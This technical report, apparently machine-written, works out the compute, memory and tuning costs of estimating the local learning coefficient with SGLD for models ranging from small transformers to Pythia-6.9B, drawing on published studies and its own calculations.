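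They also reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so that every checkpoint gets the same sequence of batches and injected noise. This takes no extra compute and makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. But a smooth curve is then weaker evidence that the estimates are precise, because neighbouring checkpoints share much of their random error.

### Checking the loss trace

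The simplest way to check a chain is to plot its loss at every step. A healthy trace starts at the baseline, rises and then levels off, and only the level part should go into the average. Hoogland and colleagues show three ways in which it can go wrong:

- If the estimate shoots upwards, the gradient term is too large. A smaller step size or a lower nβ usually fixes this.
- If the estimate is still climbing when the chain ends, the chain hasn't settled. It needs more steps or a larger step size.
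- If the estimate goes negative, the chain has escaped to lower-loss weights and needs a stronger pull.

Furman and Lau warn that the trace has to be truly flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. For example, suppose a loss has 100 steep directions, where ηa is 0.1, and 100 shallow ones, where it is 0.0001. Without a pull, every direction should contribute one half, for a total of 100. The steep directions settle within about 50 steps and contribute 50. The shallow ones contribute about 0.5 by step 100 and 1 by step 200, so the estimate rises from 50.5 to 51 over the second half of a 200-step chain, ignoring the small error from the step size. With ordinary sampling noise this would look flat, but the estimate is only about half the correct value. The shallow directions would need about 30,000 steps to reach 95% of their contribution.

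It also matters which quantity is on the plot. Hoogland and colleagues plot a running estimate, which averages all the steps so far. They update it after step τ with

λ̂_τ = [(τ − 1)·λ̂_(τ−1) + nβ·(loss at step τ − baseline)]/τ

The running estimate needs no stored history and fluctuates much less than the raw loss, but it reacts slowly. If the loss rises steadily for 100 steps and then stays level, the running estimate is still 25% too low at step 200 and 5% too low at step 1,000. The running estimate may therefore keep climbing long after the chain has settled. Plotting the raw loss next to it shows whether the chain has settled.

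### The acceptance probability

A loss trace shows obvious instability, but not a step size that is moderately too large. To detect this, Furman and Lau borrow a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of step as SGLD, using the full gradient, and then accepts or rejects it at random. The rejections exactly correct the error from taking finite steps, so frequent rejections mean the steps are too large.

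SGLD accepts every step. Furman and Lau only calculate how likely MALA would have been to accept it:

1. Take the weights before and after a step, w and w′.
2. Calculate how much more or less probable w′ is than w under the target distribution, p(w′)/p(w).
3. Calculate the probability density q(w′|w) of proposing w′ from w, and the density q(w|w′) of the reverse move. Each is a normal distribution with variance η, centred where the gradient step alone would have led.
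4. Multiply the ratio from step 2 by q(w|w′)/q(w′|w). If the result is above 1, record 1.
5. Average the recorded values over the chain.

Furman and Lau write the proposal density with a step size half that of SGLD, so one must be converted before both are used in the same program. They recommend an average acceptance probability between 0.90 and 0.95. To save compute, they suggest computing it at only a fraction of the steps, such as one in twenty. If this uses the step's own minibatch, it needs one more forward and backward pass at w′, so checking one step in twenty adds about 5% to the sampling compute.

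Their advice for acceptance rates outside this range is backwards. They recommend increasing the step size when the rate is too low and decreasing it when the rate is too high. But they also explain that a low rate means large numerical errors, and reducing those requires smaller steps. A high rate leaves room for larger steps, which allow a shorter chain.

We can calculate the error that the acceptance target allows when the loss is made of many identical bowls. With 1,000 bowls, an acceptance of about 0.9 corresponds to ηa = 0.1, which makes the estimate 2.6% too high. With a million, it corresponds to ηa = 0.01 and an error of 0.25%. If the acceptance is 0.80, halving the step size raises it to about 0.93. Real networks aren't this uniform, but the example suggests that the target is strict enough to keep this kind of error small.

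A good acceptance probability doesn't show that the chain has settled. In the example with steep and shallow directions, an even smaller step size would bring the acceptance probability closer to 1 but make the estimate worse. The check can also miss gradient noise if it uses the same minibatch at both points, because it then measures the error in following that minibatch's loss, not the difference between that loss and the full loss. The check works best together with the loss trace, since the acceptance probability gives an upper limit on the step size and the trace shows whether the chain is long enough.

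### A published calibration

The guide by Hoogland and colleagues describes how they chose the settings for their regression transformer. They didn't search over η, nβ and γ directly, but over the step size and two products:

β̃ = η·nβ/2 and γ̃ = η·γ/4

The first product sets how far the loss gradient moves the weights at each step, and the second sets how strongly each step pulls them back. Stability depends on these products, so it makes sense to search over them. If nβ triples and η stays the same, a step size that worked before may be three times too large. Holding β̃ fixed keeps the gradient step the same size.

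Their published plot shows the results at training step 27,072 and appears to cover 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 combinations of settings, with chains of about 4,000 steps. The final settings correspond to β̃ = 0.01 and γ̃ = 0.001, which is why they used nβ = 66.7 for this model. Their rule, m/log m, is only a starting point and would have given 148 for the model's batches of 1,024.

If each trial used one chain, the 144 trials took 576,000 steps in total. A final estimate uses 10 chains of 5,000 steps, so the search took about as many steps as 11.5 final estimates. A curve with 100 checkpoints would take nearly nine times as many steps as the search. A broad sweep is practical for a model this small, with around 50,000 parameters.

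They then checked the chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints. Settings that work well at the end of training can make chains diverge earlier in training, which Hoogland and colleagues attribute to a more complex loss landscape there.

### What the DevInterp library offers

Most of the practical guidance on choosing these settings comes with DevInterp. The documentation for its first version, Timaeus' *devinterp package*, describes a tool that runs one estimate for every combination of step size and inverse temperature. By default, it tries eight step sizes between 0.000001 and 0.01 and eight inverse temperatures, for a total of 64 runs. It averages the last 50 steps of each run and plots the estimates against both settings.

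A flat region of such a plot is a good place to choose settings from, because moderate changes in either one hardly affect the estimate there. The tool can also show the true LLC for comparison, though this is unknown for most networks. Flatness is then useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out an error that affects the whole region equally.

The default_nbeta function in version 1.2 of DevInterp calculates nβ from the data loader, which supplies the minibatches. It uses the batch size as n, rather than the dataset size, so it follows the same m/log m rule as Hoogland and colleagues. The developers warned in the same release that estimating the LLC is "more of an art than a science".

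The examples in DevInterp 2.0, released in 2026, set nβ directly to 30, with a step size of 0.001, four chains and 200 draws. The developers warn that all sampling is sensitive to these choices. Urdshals and colleagues used the same values for Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model they studied, but reduced the step size to 0.0001 for Pythia-410M. The example values are therefore not safe to copy to a larger model without testing.

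### What a sweep costs

Published running times for LLC estimates can leave out the time spent searching for sampler settings. Urdshals and colleagues credit a co-author with the initial sweeps for Pythia but don't report how many trials the sweeps involved or how long they took. Furman and Lau list the settings they chose for each size of deep linear network, but not how many others they tried.

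We can still calculate how much compute a search would take from the reported time for a single estimate, which for Pythia-6.9B is 3.5 hours on one H200. For example, trying five step sizes, three values of γ and three of nβ gives 45 combinations, which would take about 158 GPU-hours to test at one checkpoint and about 473 at three. DevInterp's default grid of 64 runs would take 224 GPU-hours at one checkpoint.

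| Search (illustrative) | Trials | Hours per trial | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, three checkpoints | 135 | 3.5 | 473 |
| Full grid, one checkpoint | 45 | 3.5 | 158 |
| Full grid, one checkpoint, one chain per trial | 45 | 0.88 | 39 |
| Step size first, then γ and nβ, one checkpoint | 13 | 3.5 | 46 |
| Step size first, then γ and nβ, one checkpoint, one chain per trial | 13 | 0.88 | 11 |
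| Full estimates with the chosen settings, three checkpoints | 3 | 3.5 | 11 |

The last two rows together form a complete search, with a low-compute exploration followed by a check on three checkpoints. It takes about 22 GPU-hours, less than 5% of what the full grid takes on three checkpoints. If any checkpoint fails the final check, the search has to continue and uses more GPU-hours.

### Ways to shorten the search, and their risks

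**Searching in stages.** In the 13-trial search, we first test five step sizes with the middle values of γ and nβ. We then keep the best step size and test the eight remaining combinations of γ and nβ. The settings can interact, so the best step size at the middle temperature may be too large at a higher one. Searching over β̃ and γ̃, as Hoogland and colleagues did, reduces this problem. The search can also start with widely spaced values and then add closer ones around the best result, but a coarse grid can miss a narrow region of good settings.

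Running one chain per trial instead of four cuts the compute to a quarter, but removes the comparison between chains. Cutting the number of steps is riskier. If ηa is 4.1 in one direction, just above the stability limit, the displacement grows by 5% per step, so it is 3.4 times larger after 25 steps and 130 times larger after 100. A 25-step trial might pass a setting that ruins the full estimate. Short trials also can't show whether the slow directions ever settle. They are therefore better for ruling out settings than for choosing the best one. Stopping a trial as soon as its loss becomes NaN is safe and saves compute at large step sizes.

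Tuning on one checkpoint instead of three cuts the tuning compute by two thirds, but the settings may fail elsewhere in training. Furman and Lau saw a similar problem across networks. They tuned once for each of six size ranges, but the acceptance probability still varied widely between networks in the same range, and some chains diverged. They conclude that the right step size depends on the local shape of the loss as well as the model's size. If there is only enough compute to tune on a few checkpoints, it makes sense to spread them across training and include an early one.

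An unexpected value on the finished curve can also result from poor tuning. Urdshals and colleagues got a very large estimate for one late checkpoint of Pythia-14M and left it out of most of their analyses because they suspected the original training run had become unstable. They may well be right, but a step size too large for that checkpoint would also give a very large estimate. Repeating the estimate with a smaller step size and a longer chain takes little compute and can tell the two causes apart.

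A search over dozens of settings also produces many curves, and researchers have no true value to check them against. If they pick the settings that produce the most interesting curve, its features will be poor evidence about the network. They can reduce this risk without extra compute by deciding in advance what counts as a pass, such as an acceptance above 0.90 and a flat trace at every test checkpoint.

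When the curve has many checkpoints, the chosen settings affect total compute more than the search does. Every checkpoint should use the same settings to keep the estimates comparable, so the least stable checkpoint limits the step size for all of them. If that checkpoint needs steps half as large as the others do, every chain takes about twice as many steps to settle, which roughly doubles the compute for the whole curve.

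## How does the cost grow with model size?

If the number of steps stays the same, the compute for one LLC estimate grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Larger models also tend to need smaller step sizes, and if researchers run longer chains to compensate, compute grows faster than the parameter count. Memory also limits model size. The sampler needs about 16 bytes per parameter in 32-bit precision, so a single H200 runs out of memory at just under 9 billion parameters.

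### Compute per step

Urdshals and colleagues used batches of 65,536 tokens for every Pythia model. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one step takes 5.5 × 10¹² operations for Pythia-14M and 2.7 × 10¹⁵ for Pythia-6.9B, nearly 500 times as many. Running time grows more slowly than the operation count among the smallest models, because their matrices are too small to use a GPU fully.

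For every Pythia model, an estimate of the same length as the one for Pythia-6.9B takes less than 0.01% of the training compute, because estimation and training compute are both proportional to parameter count and all the models trained on the same number of tokens. An estimate for a larger model takes a larger share of training compute only if it needs more sampling steps.

### Deep linear networks: smaller steps, longer chains

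Furman and Lau cover the widest range of sizes, with deep linear networks of about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. They chose new sampler settings for each size range, used batches of 500 examples and kept only the last 10% of each chain. The last column of the table is calculated from their settings.

| Parameters | Hidden layers | Examples in dataset | Step size | Steps | Steps kept | Operations per chain (calculated) |
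|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

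From the first row to the last, the parameter count grows by a factor of 100,000 and the compute by a factor of 500,000. Furman and Lau explain that larger models need smaller steps to stay stable, so their chains must be longer.

Their table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the dataset also changes. The number of steps rises only once, between 10,000 and 100,000 parameters, where the dataset also becomes ten times larger. At the theoretical temperature, the larger dataset raises nβ from about 8,700 to 72,000, which calls for a smaller step size even if the network stays the same. Over the whole table, the step size falls 25-fold, but its product with nβ falls only threefold. Between 100,000 and 100 million parameters, where the dataset stays fixed, the step size falls fivefold and the number of steps doesn't change.

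Larger models should still need smaller steps, because each direction adds a little numerical error to every step and these errors accumulate. In the earlier example of identical bowls, an acceptance probability of about 0.9 allowed ηa = 0.1 with 1,000 bowls but only 0.01 with a million. The allowed step size is therefore inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of directions. This predicts a tenfold reduction for a thousandfold increase, whereas Furman and Lau reduced the step size fivefold over the same range.

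Ji and colleagues made a similar adjustment within a single model. For Pythia-1B, they used a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ when sampling the weights of one attention head and 5 × 10⁻⁶ when sampling the full model. A head has about 2.1 million weights, and the full model has about 480 times as many. The cube-root rule predicts a step about eight times smaller for the full model, and theirs was five times smaller. This suggests that the rule is roughly right, but it doesn't test the rule because they scaled the step size by hand.

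### Pythia: smaller steps, shorter chains

Urdshals and colleagues also reduced the step size for larger models, but shortened the chains. Each estimate used four chains. The last column is again calculated.

| Model | Step size | Steps per chain | Operations per estimate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1 × 10⁻³ | 200 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Pythia-31M | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Pythia-70M | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
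| Pythia-160M | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pythia-410M | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Pythia-1B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

Pythia-1B has 2.4 times as many parameters as Pythia-410M, but its estimate uses half as many steps, so it takes only about 22% more operations.

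As the step size fell, Furman and Lau's chains became five times longer, while those for Pythia became half as long. Between Pythia-14M and Pythia-6.9B, the step size falls 333-fold, so the product of step size and number of steps falls 667-fold. Keeping this product constant would require about 67,000 steps for Pythia-6.9B, and the 3.5-hour estimate would then take about 97 days on the same GPU. That figure is probably too high, because preconditioned SGLD rescales the step for each weight and the listed step sizes aren't strictly comparable between models.

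The studies also had different goals. Furman and Lau wanted to match a known value, so they could see when a chain was too short, whereas Urdshals and colleagues had no known value to check against.

Despite this difference, both used about the same compute per parameter at their largest size. A chain for a deep linear network with 100 million parameters processes 25 million examples, and the four chains for Pythia-6.9B process 26 million tokens. The examples are split into 50,000 small batches, and the tokens into 400 large ones. Larger batches don't give a chain more steps to settle.

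### Memory

Preconditioned SGLD stores four numbers for each parameter: the current weight, the checkpoint's weight, the gradient and the RMSProp average. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so each parameter needs 16 bytes of memory. The totals below are calculated from that figure.

| Parameters | One copy | Four copies | H200s needed for the four copies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 28 GB | 110 GB | 1 |
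| 9 billion | 36 GB | 144 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion | 280 GB | 1,120 GB | 8 |

An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so Pythia-6.9B leaves about 31 GB for everything else. Most of this goes to activations, the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. The model has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Keeping just one such vector per layer for all 65,536 tokens would take 34 GB in 32-bit numbers, and a backward pass normally needs several. To fit the batch in memory, a program can process it in smaller pieces and add up the gradients, which gives the same step for the same number of operations. It can also discard activations and recompute them later, which takes extra compute.

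A second chain running at the same time can share the checkpoint's weights but needs its own copy of the other three quantities. For Pythia-6.9B, those copies take another 83 GB, so one H200 has to run the four chains one at a time.

Training with RMSProp needs the same quantities except the checkpoint's weights. Adam, the optimizer most often used for language models, keeps two averages per weight, so by this count it needs about as much memory as the sampler.

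Using 16-bit numbers throughout would halve the memory, but rounding can interfere with the sampler. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart. With the Pythia-6.9B settings, and ignoring the rescaling of individual weights, if a weight is 0.01 away from its checkpoint value, the pull moves it back by only 0.0000045 per step. If the program applies the pull as a separate update, rounding leaves the weight unchanged. Keeping the current weights in 32 bits and storing only the checkpoint's weights in 16 bits is safer and still saves 14 GB for this model.

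### Extending the arithmetic to 70 billion parameters

Nobody appears to have published an LLC estimate for a model with 70 billion parameters, so all the figures here are calculations. They assume the batch size and number of chains used for Pythia. The first column of GPU-hours assumes the speed of the Pythia-6.9B run, and the second assumes 40% of the H200's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Assumption about chain length | Steps per chain | GPU-hours at the Pythia run's speed | GPU-hours at 40% of peak |
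|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for Pythia-6.9B | 100 | 36 | 8 |
| Grows with the cube root of model size | 217 | 77 | 17 |
| Grows in proportion to model size | 1,014 | 360 | 78 |

The result varies by a factor of ten with the chain length, which is uncertain, and by a factor of almost five with the efficiency of the software. An organisation that trains models of this size has enough compute for a single estimate even at the highest figure, but a curve would multiply that figure by the number of checkpoints.

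The four copies take 1,120 GB, and eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves almost nothing for activations. Two servers with eight H200s each would be a more realistic minimum. Each of the 16 GPUs would then hold 70 GB of the sampler's data and have about as much free.

Splitting a model like this adds communication. Before a GPU can process a layer, it has to fetch the parts of that layer's weights that the other GPUs hold. It does this once in the forward pass and usually again in the backward pass, and then the GPUs exchange their gradients. With 32-bit numbers, each GPU receives about 790 GB per step. At 450 GB per second, the one-way speed of the links between H200s in a server, that takes 1.8 seconds. The calculations in each step take about 20 seconds at the Pythia run's speed, or 4 seconds at 40% of peak. Communication would add between 9% and 41% to that time if the GPUs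 computed nothing while they waited for data. Links between servers are usually slower, but a program can avoid some of the delay by fetching one layer while it computes another.

The sampler's own operations are easy to split across GPUs because the noise, the pull toward the checkpoint and the RMSProp scaling act on each weight separately. Each GPU can update its own part of the model without further communication. GPUs holding different parts need different random seeds, or those parts would get the same noise.

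### Published runs on larger models

Timaeus, which develops these methods, reports in its review of 2024 that sampling takes more memory than training, but that splitting the data and model across GPUs in the usual ways keeps this manageable. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around its weights. It also found that the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the parameter count, though it had worried that larger models would need far more. A few hundred samples over a handful of chains often gave consistent results. In a 2025 grant update, Timaeus writes that it has overcome the engineering obstacles to LLC estimation for models with billions of parameters.

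These reports are good evidence that the sampler runs at this scale, since the Pythia-6.9B experiments followed. They are weaker evidence that a few hundred samples are enough, because results can be consistent with each other and still share the same error. Neither report gives running times, hardware or sample counts by model size.

Timaeus planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. Published work has not reached that scale. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues listed Pythia-6.9B and a 9-billion-parameter reward model as the largest models to which researchers had applied LLC estimation or related methods.

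Some of this research now comes from Resolution, a new nonprofit first launched as Sequent. It brings together researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team. Its founders include Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, all from Timaeus.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used preconditioned SGLD to sample around the weights of a reward model built on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 9B. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores in training. They measured the reward model's susceptibilities and did not estimate its LLC. Susceptibilities describe how the average loss of the sampled weights on a benchmark would change if one training example counted for more.

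This calculation requires many more loss evaluations than an LLC estimate does. Each draw needs the loss on all 74,508 training examples, and each example is a pair of responses. One draw therefore takes about 149,000 forward passes, as much compute as roughly 1,550 SGLD steps on batches of 32 responses. If researchers can run this calculation at 9 billion parameters, they should also be able to run an LLC estimate with a few hundred steps.

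For Gemma 2 9B, Wang and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻⁷, which is 30 times smaller than the one used for Pythia-6.9B. Model size is unlikely to be the main reason, since the Gemma model is only about 1.3 times larger. The intervention strengths they report imply an nβ of about 300, ten times the Pythia value, and a higher nβ requires smaller steps. They also applied their results to Gemma 2 27B, but they reused the 9B measurements instead of sampling the larger model.

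For hardware and running time, the 3.5 hours on one H200 for Pythia-6.9B remains the most specific figure.

### Transferring settings between sizes

The right step size depends on the model, so researchers have to repeat the tuning sweep at each size, and the sweep takes the most compute for the largest models. Furman and Lau suggest that μ-parameterization might reduce this problem. Greg Yang and colleagues developed the method for training, so that researchers could tune a small network and reuse its settings on a large one.

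μ-parameterization scales a network's learning rates and initial weights with the width of its layers, so that one optimizer step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at every width. Without this scaling, a learning rate that works for a narrow network can be too high for a wide one. Each unit adds up inputs from the layer before, so when an optimizer changes all the incoming weights in the direction that lowers the loss, the effects add up and the unit's output changes more in a wide layer.

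Furman and Lau mention this as future work but didn't test it. The later studies of Pythia and Gemma don't show whether it works for sampling. Urdshals and colleagues list separate step sizes for different models, and Ji and colleagues adjusted theirs by hand. Timaeus instead says that RMSProp-style scaling makes the results less sensitive to the settings, but the Pythia step sizes still fell 333-fold with that scaling.

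Those step sizes allow a rough comparison with the rule. For optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient, μ-parameterization makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to their width. Pythia-6.9B is 32 times as wide as Pythia-14M, so its step size should be 32 times smaller. Urdshals and colleagues made it ten times smaller still. Some of the gap may be due to depth, since Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers instead of 6, and they may also have chosen cautiously.

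A sampler also has settings that an ordinary optimizer doesn't, such as γ, the strength of the pull toward the checkpoint. With γ = 300, the pull alone would let each weight spread by about 0.058 around its checkpoint value. In Pythia-14M, where a unit in the main layers typically adds up 128 inputs, independent changes of this size shift the sum by about 0.65 times a typical input. In Pythia-6.9B, with 4,096 inputs, they shift it by 3.7 times. Keeping the shift equal would require a γ 32 times higher in the larger model, so transferring only the step size would leave the two samplers exploring very different neighbourhoods.

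Testing the idea on small models wouldn't take much compute. Researchers could tune the sampler on Pythia-14M, predict the settings for Pythia-410M and compare them with those found by a direct search. At the speed of the Pythia-6.9B run, one estimate for Pythia-410M takes about 25 minutes, so a search over 45 combinations of settings would take about 19 GPU-hours.

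## What does it cost to measure a whole training run, and how can the bill be cut?

Measuring the LLC at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B would take about 539 H200-hours, or about 1.3% of the compute used to train the model. For a small model, measuring the LLC across training can take dozens of times as much compute as the training itself. Measuring each part of a network separately multiplies the compute required. The simplest ways to save compute are to measure fewer checkpoints and run fewer chains at each one.

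### Adding up the total

The compute for a study is

total = tuning + (checkpoints × seeds × weight subsets × datasets × cost per estimate)

Seeds are separate training runs of the same model that start from different random weights. A weight subset is a part of the network that researchers measure on its own, such as one attention head. A basic curve uses one seed, one subset (the whole network) and one dataset, so the total compute depends mainly on the number of checkpoints.

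EleutherAI published 154 Pythia checkpoints, taken at step 0, at the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Estimating the local learning coefficient takes 3.5 H200-hours per checkpoint, or 539 H200-hours for all of them. The staged search for sampler settings would add about 22 hours. The estimates don't depend on one another, so someone with 154 GPUs could finish them all in an afternoon.

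The 154 estimates process 4.0 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion in training. *Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) reports that training the 6.9B model took 33,500 GPU-hours on A100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. The curve takes 1.6% as many GPU-hours, but on H200s, which have about three times the peak speed. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training ran at a third of the A100's peak. If the sampler reached a third of the H200's peak, the curve would take about 140 GPU-hours.

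Storage adds little to the total cost. At 16 bits per weight, each checkpoint takes 13.8 GB and all 154 take 2.1 TB. At 100 MB per second, a checkpoint downloads in a little over two minutes. A program can download the next checkpoint while it measures the current one and delete each one afterwards, so the 2.1 TB never has to be on disk at once.

At assumed prices of $3 per H200-hour and $20 per terabyte per month, measuring the Pythia-6.9B curve costs about $1,600 and storing the checkpoints costs about $42 a month. In 2023, researchers developing these methods described checkpoint storage as the main cost of studying changes over training, and said it was low. That is reasonable for keeping the checkpoints of a model that someone is training anyway, but it omits the cost of sampling.

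### Published curves

Hoogland and colleagues used far more compute to measure their small transformers than to train them. Training their two-layer language model took about 6 hours on an A100, and estimating the LLC across its checkpoints took about 200 hours. The table compares their two models with the full LLC curve for Pythia-6.9B at the settings Urdshals and colleagues used. The last two columns are calculated from the amount of data processed.

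| Model | Checkpoints | Chains × steps | One estimate, relative to training | Whole curve, relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model | about 500 | 20 × 200 | 8% | 40 times |
| Regression transformer | 190 | 10 × 5,000 | 40% | 76 times |
| Pythia-6.9B | 154 | 4 × 100 | 0.009% | 1.3% |

Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints of the language model, one every 10 steps, but used every 100th step for most of their analysis. The table is based on the assumption that they did the same for the LLC, which gives 500 estimates. At the speed of the training run, these would take 240 hours, which roughly matches the 200 hours they report.

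They later trained the same model from other seeds and used fewer chains. Each run took about 1.5 hours to train on Google's TPU chips, and estimating its LLC curve took about 2 hours. If sampling ran as fast as training, even one chain at each of 500 checkpoints would take about 3 hours, so they probably measured fewer checkpoints as well. Training and measuring a new seed therefore takes a little over twice as much compute as training it alone.

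Urdshals and colleagues measured Pythia checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable. EleutherAI's schedule has 89 checkpoints in that range, and measuring all of them for the 6.9B model would take 312 H200-hours. Including the eight smaller models would about double the compute.

### Keeping the same settings for the whole run

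Choosing new sampler settings at every checkpoint would take more compute than estimating the curve. Even the low-compute search, with 13 trials of one chain each, takes about 11 hours for Pythia-6.9B. Repeating it at 154 checkpoints would take about 1,750 hours.

Changing the settings between checkpoints would also make the curve hard to interpret, because the estimate depends on them. In a direction with curvature 2 and nβ = 30, lowering γ from 300 to 100 raises that direction's contribution to the estimate from 0.08 to 0.19. If γ changed halfway along the curve, the estimate would jump even if the network had stayed the same.

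A small change in settings may have affected a published result. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured the same two-layer language model on several new datasets. The original curve fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, but on some of the new datasets the fall came between steps 5,500 and 8,000. They think a slight increase in nβ, to 30, is a more likely cause than the datasets.

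Using the same settings at every checkpoint doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, a direction contributes 0.08 to the estimate if its curvature is 2 and 0.25 if its curvature is 10, although the true contribution is 0.5 in both cases. The estimate can therefore rise during training because curvature increased, even if the true LLC stayed the same.

Settings chosen at a late checkpoint may fail at an early one. If the failure appears only after the other 153 estimates are finished, all of them have to be rerun to keep the curve consistent. It is therefore best to start with the checkpoints most likely to fail, particularly those from the period when the loss is falling fastest.

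If an early checkpoint fails, researchers can use gentler settings for the early part of the run and measure some later checkpoints with both sets of settings. Ten such checkpoints would add 35 hours for Pythia-6.9B. If the two sets give estimates that differ by a steady amount, researchers can cautiously compare the two parts of the curve. If the difference varies, they need to use the gentler settings for the whole curve, because there is no simple correction.

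### Measuring parts of the network

A refined LLC is estimated over only some of the weights, or with a chosen dataset in place of the training data. Wang and colleagues introduced it to track individual attention heads, the components that let a transformer use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Their model has two layers with eight heads each.

To measure one head, the sampler applies gradient steps and noise only to that head's weights and keeps the rest of the network at its checkpoint values. To measure the network on a specific dataset, the sampler computes the gradients and the recorded losses on that dataset. Each combination of head and dataset gives a different probability distribution over the weights, so each one needs new chains.

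The extra estimates can be informative. Two of the heads were induction heads, which help the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Their LLC estimates on general text were almost identical at the end of training, but on code from GitHub, one was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues then switched off each head in turn and found that the one with the higher estimate mattered more for patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

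They also needed the full curves, not just the final checkpoint. They write that they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently from a single point in training.

Wang and colleagues measured each head on general text, on GitHub code, and against the predictions of a one-layer transformer. With 16 heads and three datasets, each checkpoint needed 48 estimates. Each estimate used four chains of 200 steps, for a total of 38,400 steps per checkpoint. If the batches were the same size as in training, measuring one checkpoint took up to 77% as many sequences as the whole training run. At that rate, measuring 100 checkpoints would take as much data as 77 training runs. Wang and colleagues also measured heads in three additional training runs.

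The comparison with the one-layer model ran both models on existing text and used the difference between their predicted probabilities as the loss. This takes one extra forward pass through a small model, whereas generating new text requires a separate pass for each token.

They also measured the whole network on stories, encyclopedia text, scientific abstracts, human languages and programming languages. Except for the programming languages, the curves looked much like the original curve shifted up or down. This suggests that measuring a new dataset at just five or ten checkpoints first could save compute. If the difference from the original curve is nearly constant, the remaining estimates will probably add little.

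### Why freezing weights saves so little

One attention head in Pythia-6.9B has about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03% of the total. But measuring one head takes far more than 0.03% of the compute needed to measure the whole network, because the sampler still has to compute the whole network's loss.

Of the six operations per weight and token in an ordinary SGLD step, freezing a weight removes only the two that calculate its gradient. The backward pass can also stop once it reaches the chosen head, so the saving depends on where the head is:

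- For a head in the first layer, the gradients have to travel through nearly the whole network, and a step takes about four of the six operations.
- For a head in the last layer, almost the entire backward pass disappears, and a step takes about two of the six.
- Averaged over all layers, a step takes about three of the six, or half the compute of a full step.

Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. If each head takes 1.75 H200-hours (half of 3.5), measuring all 1,024 heads at one checkpoint would take about 1,800 H200-hours. Measuring them at all 154 checkpoints would take about 276,000 H200-hours, roughly seven times the compute used to train the model. Using three datasets would triple that. At this size, researchers have to choose a few heads or measure whole layers instead.

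Freezing all the weights outside the chosen head saves a lot of memory. The sampler then needs gradients, RMSProp averages and a second copy of the weights only for that head. These add about 25 MB to the 28 GB that the network's weights take up at 32 bits. Several chains could then share one GPU and one copy of the frozen weights.

Researchers could also reuse part of the forward pass. The layers below the chosen head never change during sampling, so they always give the same output for the same batch. A program could save these outputs and use them for every head in the layer. The saved outputs would take about 54 GB at 16 bits for a 100-step chain on Pythia-6.9B. If many heads shared them, the average compute per step would fall from about three of the six operations to about two.

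### Choosing which checkpoints to measure

Networks usually change quickly at the start of training and slowly later on, so it makes sense to space checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the length of the training run then adds only a fixed number of checkpoints, whereas saving one every 1,000 steps would double the number. For their regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues combined 100 linearly spaced checkpoints with 90 logarithmically spaced ones.

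The two-layer language model's LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and rose both before and after. Seeing the fall clearly takes perhaps three checkpoints inside that period. About 70 logarithmically spaced checkpoints between steps 100 and 50,000 would guarantee three, whereas measuring every 100 steps would require about 500 checkpoints. With only 20 logarithmically spaced checkpoints, each step number would be about 1.4 times the previous one, so the whole fall could lie between two checkpoints.

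The table gives the time for several ways of measuring Pythia-6.9B. The figures are based on 3.5 hours per estimate with four chains and exclude tuning.

| Plan | Estimates | H200-hours, four chains | H200-hours, one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public checkpoints | 154 | 539 | 135 |
| Every checkpoint from step 2,000 to 90,000 | 89 | 312 | 78 |
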